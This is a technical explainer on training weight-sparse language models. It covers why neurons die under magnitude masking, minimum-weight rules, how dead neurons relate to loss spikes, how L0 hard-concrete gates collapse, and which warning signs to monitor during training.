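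A neuron that has lost all its incoming and outgoing weights can't recover, even though the OpenAI procedure computes gradients for weights at zero. A neuron that has lost only its incoming weights probably can't recover either, because OpenAI's activation rule blocks the gradient through every activation it sets to zero. Without inputs, the neuron has an activation of zero, so it receives no gradient unless so few neurons are active that the rule has to keep some zeros.

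A neuron that loses only its outgoing weights can later lose its incoming ones too. The incoming weights now get zero gradient, so once Adam's leftover momentum fades, only weight decay acts on them. They shrink until they fall below the cutoff and masking removes them. The neuron avoids this only if it regains an outgoing weight first, and that weight must pass the cutoff in a single step. This is especially hard for a neuron that rarely activates, because its gradients are small on average and OpenAI's large ε shrinks the resulting steps.

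At a density of 0.001 and a width of 2,048, a neuron has on average about two incoming and two outgoing weights. If the mask were random, about 24% of neurons would lack incoming weights, outgoing weights or both, and 1.7% would lack both. Magnitude masking isn't random, so the true shares could be quite different.

### The four-weight minimum

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI required at least four nonzero weights per neuron or attention channel to reduce the number of dead neurons. They tried different minimums and concluded that the rule hurts the loss. Its effect on interpretability was unclear, and they aren't sure they would use it again. Many neurons still died, which they list as one reason their training was inefficient.

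Requiring at least four nonzero weights per neuron may hurt the loss because every matrix has a fixed number of nonzero weights, so each small weight the rule protects displaces a larger one elsewhere. The harm should be greatest in the sparsest models. If the minimum applies to incoming weights alone, it would require a density of about 0.002 at a width of 2,048, twice the target of 0.001. If it applies to incoming and outgoing weights together, it uses up nearly all of the 4.1 weights that each neuron has on average at the target density. Either way, magnitude would have little effect on how many connections each neuron gets. A combined minimum would also fail to protect a neuron with four inputs and no outputs.

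Some dead neurons may be harmless. The researchers suspect that the rule keeps irrelevant neurons alive, which could make randomly chosen neurons look harder to interpret. A model with many dead neurons is therefore not necessarily worse, although those neurons still use compute.

Too few connections can also make training fail. Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, pruned the image classifier ResNet-50 to a density of 0.02. Only one of the configurations they tried finished without numerical errors. The first layer had 188 nonzero weights, fewer than three per output channel, and leaving that layer dense removed the problem. A 2,048-wide model at density 0.001 has a similar number of weights per neuron. However, ResNet-50 normalizes each channel separately, which may destabilize training when a channel has almost no input. The OpenAI models normalize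 the whole residual vector together, so one empty channel should matter much less.

Gao and colleagues would like better ways to reinitialize dead neurons, instead of protecting weights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reinitializes dead neurons in language models that limit the number of active neurons instead of nonzero weights. Every 1,000 steps, the training code gives new random weights to any neuron that activates on fewer than 1 in 200,000 tokens. Dead neurons were rare in layers of up to 4,096 neurons but became more common in wider layers with few active neurons.

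Reinitialization would face two further problems in a weight-sparse model. The new weights must be larger than the cutoff, or the next masking step removes them. Dense Adam moments also would not prevent a cold start, because a neuron's moments decay towards zero while its gradients are zero. With β₂ = 0.999, its weights could then take oversized steps like those of regrown weights, though not with OpenAI's β₂ of 0.95.

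### Do dying neurons cause spikes?

The most direct evidence linking neuron death to loss spikes comes from models whose weights were not sparse. In *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity*, Ren and Liu (2025) trained very small transformers on an artificial language with a five-character alphabet. Every sequence was five characters long, so only 3,125 were possible, and they could check each neuron on all of them. They counted a neuron as dead if it never activated on any sequence.

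The models in this experiment had eight layers and widths of 8 to 64. They trained on 65,536 sampled sequences for 100 epochs, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. At width 64, nearly 10% of the neurons in the finished model were dead. The share of dead neurons rose in jumps during training, and these jumps closely coincided with loss spikes. After each spike, the loss returned to its previous level. Smaller models had fewer spikes.

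Ren and Liu also compared optimizers at width 64:

| Optimizer | Learning rate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 0.001 | loss spikes and jumps in dead neurons |
| SGD with momentum | 0.001 | neither |
| RMSprop | 0.0001 | unstable training and more dead neurons |
| Adam with β₁ = 0.01 | 0.0005 | worse spikes and larger swings in dead neurons |

They conclude that the running average of squared gradients plays an important part. RMSprop and Adam with a low β₁ rely on it heavily, and both were less stable than ordinary Adam despite lower learning rates.

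The result for SGD is weaker evidence because the same learning rate gives different step sizes in SGD and Adam. With a momentum of 0.9, a steady gradient g produces SGD steps of 0.01g, while Adam's steps are about 0.001 whatever the size of g. SGD therefore moves the weights less unless gradients exceed 0.1. It may have avoided spikes only because it took smaller steps, and running it at several learning rates would test this.

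Adam's formula suggests one way rare activation could lead to instability. A neuron that has been inactive for a long time has almost no gradient history. When it activates, Adam's first step for its weights can be as oversized as for a regrown weight, or about 0.003 here. With β₁ = 0.01, the step can be about 0.016, which fits the worse spikes. But with RMSprop it is only 0.001, smaller than with ordinary Adam, so oversized first steps can't be the full explanation.

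Ren and Liu describe the link between dead neurons and spikes as a correlation. Losing neurons could raise the loss, or one large update could both raise the loss and stop neurons from ever activating again. Neuron death is not necessary for a spike, because models with only attention layers also spiked, and they had no MLP neurons to lose.

These models had a density of 1 and used ReLU, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input. OpenAI's models use GELU, but their activation rule also sets many activations to exactly zero. A large update could therefore silence neurons in both kinds of model. At a density of 0.001, the update could also change the mask and disconnect neurons. To test whether neuron deaths contribute to a spike, researchers could take a model just after the spike and restore the earlier weights of only the neurons that died. If the loss fell much more than after restoring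 an equal number of other neurons, the deaths contributed.

### Learning which weights to keep

Top-k masking fixes the number of nonzero weights in advance. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, instead learn this number during training by adding a penalty for each nonzero weight. The number of nonzero weights changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore multiply each weight by a random gate z between 0 and 1 and train the probability that the gate is open.

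Each gate has one trainable number, a. At every training step, the code draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + a) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, s · (ζ − γ) + γ))

The usual constants are β = 2/3, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1 (this β is separate from Adam's). With these values, s is stretched to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipped to between 0 and 1. The gate z can therefore be exactly 0 or 1, or any value in between, where a gradient can flow. Its distribution is called the hard concrete distribution.

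The probability that gate j is open has a simple formula, so training can minimize the expected number of nonzero weights directly:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ P_j, where P_j = sigmoid(a_j − β ln(−γ/ζ)) ≈ sigmoid(a_j + 1.6)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. After training, the model replaces the random gate with the fixed value min(1, max(0, 1.2 · sigmoid(a) − 0.1)). The next table shows calculated values for both.

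| a | Chance that the gate is open in training | Fixed gate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 0 | 83% | 0.50 |
| −2 | 40% | 0.04 |
| −2.4 | 31% | 0 |
| −5 | 3% | 0 |

The density measured during training can be misleading, because a gate that is closed 60% of the time in training still counts as nonzero afterwards. Gale and colleagues found this with an image classifier that was sparse during training but had no zero weights once training ended.

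The penalty strength also sets the density only indirectly. *Position* (2025) had to try strengths between 0.001 and 1, training a model at each, to find one that gave a density of 0.5. Each of its gates controlled a whole unit rather than a single weight.

### When every gate closes

Gao and colleagues tried hard-concrete gates on a toy language-modelling task. With strong penalties, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning. Top-k masking can't fail this way, because it always keeps k weights in each matrix.

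A small calculation shows why the gates can all close even when keeping them open would be better. Suppose that two weights in a row, one into a neuron and one out of it, lower the prediction loss by 1 if both gates are open and do nothing otherwise. Each open gate costs 0.2. If both gates are open with probability p, the expected total is

−p² + 0.4p

This equals 0 when both gates are closed and −0.6 when both are open, so open gates are better. But the slope is positive for any p below 0.2, so training that starts there closes both gates. This happens because opening one gate helps only if the other is open, while the penalty applies to each gate regardless. A stronger penalty raises the threshold, and so does a longer path. With four gates in a row and the same penalty per gate, p has to start above 0.58 for the gates to open.

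*Occam's Gates* (2015) had already identified closing every gate as an attractive short-term solution, and raised the penalty gradually to give the model time to explore. The original method also starts all the gates at nearly the same value, so they can all fall below the threshold together.

Gao and colleagues made two changes:

- They drew the starting values from a scaled Bernoulli distribution, so that a fixed share of the parameters started at zero and the rest did not.
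- They put a floor under the sparsity penalty, so that closing more gates brought no further reward once the penalty reached it.

They introduced the floor to prevent the collapse and to control the final density. They describe the new starting values only as a way to improve performance, but the example suggests that these values could also help prevent collapse. If every gate starts with a 10% chance of being open, all the pairs in the example close. If 10% of the gates start fully open and the rest closed, 1% of the pairs have both gates open, and those pairs stay open.

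A floor on the total penalty doesn't protect individual layers, because all the gates in one layer could close while those in other layers stay open. It also has no effect on other loss terms that reward closed gates. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) describes image classifiers that became much sparser than their target because the weight-decay term depended on the probability that each gate was open, so closing a gate removed its weight from that term. Leaving the gate probabilities out of the weight-decay term removed this incentive.

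### Gates compared with magnitude

Even with both changes, Gao and colleagues got a slightly higher loss with hard-concrete gates than with top-k masking at every sparsity they tried. This is a reason to prefer top-k, but they tested only a toy task and published no learning curves that might show how often the gates collapsed.

Earlier results depended heavily on the model and the density. Louizos and colleagues used one gate per neuron and had good results with small image classifiers. Their handwritten-digit network had an error rate of 1.8% when it kept roughly 10% of its weights and 1.4% when it kept roughly 26%.

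Gale and colleagues used one gate per weight in much larger models, at densities from 0.5 down to 0.02. In a translation transformer, the gates matched or slightly beat magnitude pruning at the higher densities, but magnitude pruning did better at the lowest ones. Magnitude pruning also trained 1.24 times as fast. The gates' worse results at low density are surprising because the gates could keep more weights in some layers than in others, while magnitude pruning removed the same share from every layer.

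Across hundreds of ResNet-50 runs with the gates, the model either kept all its weights and its normal accuracy, or became sparse and did no better than random guessing. Gale and colleagues tried 20 penalty strengths, four initial gate settings, longer training and different gate distributions, but none helped. They trained ResNet-50 with SGD and the transformer with Adam, so the optimizer could partly explain the difference.

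These experiments suggest that gates are unlikely to work at a density of 0.001 without further changes. The collapse threshold should matter more at that density, because most gates must close while those along useful paths all stay open at the same time.

### Warning signs before the loss rises

A neuron should count as connected only if it has both incoming and outgoing weights, which can be checked from the mask alone. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) shows how much checking only one direction can overcount connected neurons in small networks. With one method, an average of 35.8 neurons had incoming weights, but only 26.2 also had outgoing weights. With another, all 200 neurons had outgoing weights, but only 55.7 on average also had incoming weights.

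A connected neuron can still be inactive, so researchers also need to record when each neuron last activated. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) tracks this in models with sparse activations and counts a neuron as dead for a training step if it stays at zero for all of that step's roughly one million tokens. By this measure, more than 30% of neurons were dead at the recommended setting. Some of them may respond only to rare text, so it is safer to check a longer window before reinitializing a neuron. Checking the size of its gradients also helps, because an inactive neuron can't recover without intervention if the gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights are all exactly zero.

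In the OpenAI models, the dense bigram table can keep the total loss reasonable even when the sparse network is failing. Comparing the full model's loss with the loss from the table alone would detect this, because a shrinking gap means the sparse network is contributing less.

For learned gates, a falling L0 penalty can be a warning sign. In the ResNet-50 runs, training looked fairly normal until the penalty began to fall, and then accuracy collapsed. Researchers should therefore save a checkpoint when the penalty starts to fall, and track each layer's density with both the random training gates and the fixed final ones.

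*DynamicGate MLP Conditional Computation via Learned Structural Dropout and Input Dependent Gating* (2026) recommends a similar comparison for input-dependent gates. If the average probability of opening stays high but the final gates are zero, the cutoff is too strict, and changing it may be enough. If the probability itself drops quickly, the penalty is rising too fast or the gates have become too steep to train well. Training should then return to an earlier checkpoint with a weaker penalty, because closed gates may no longer receive enough gradient to reopen.
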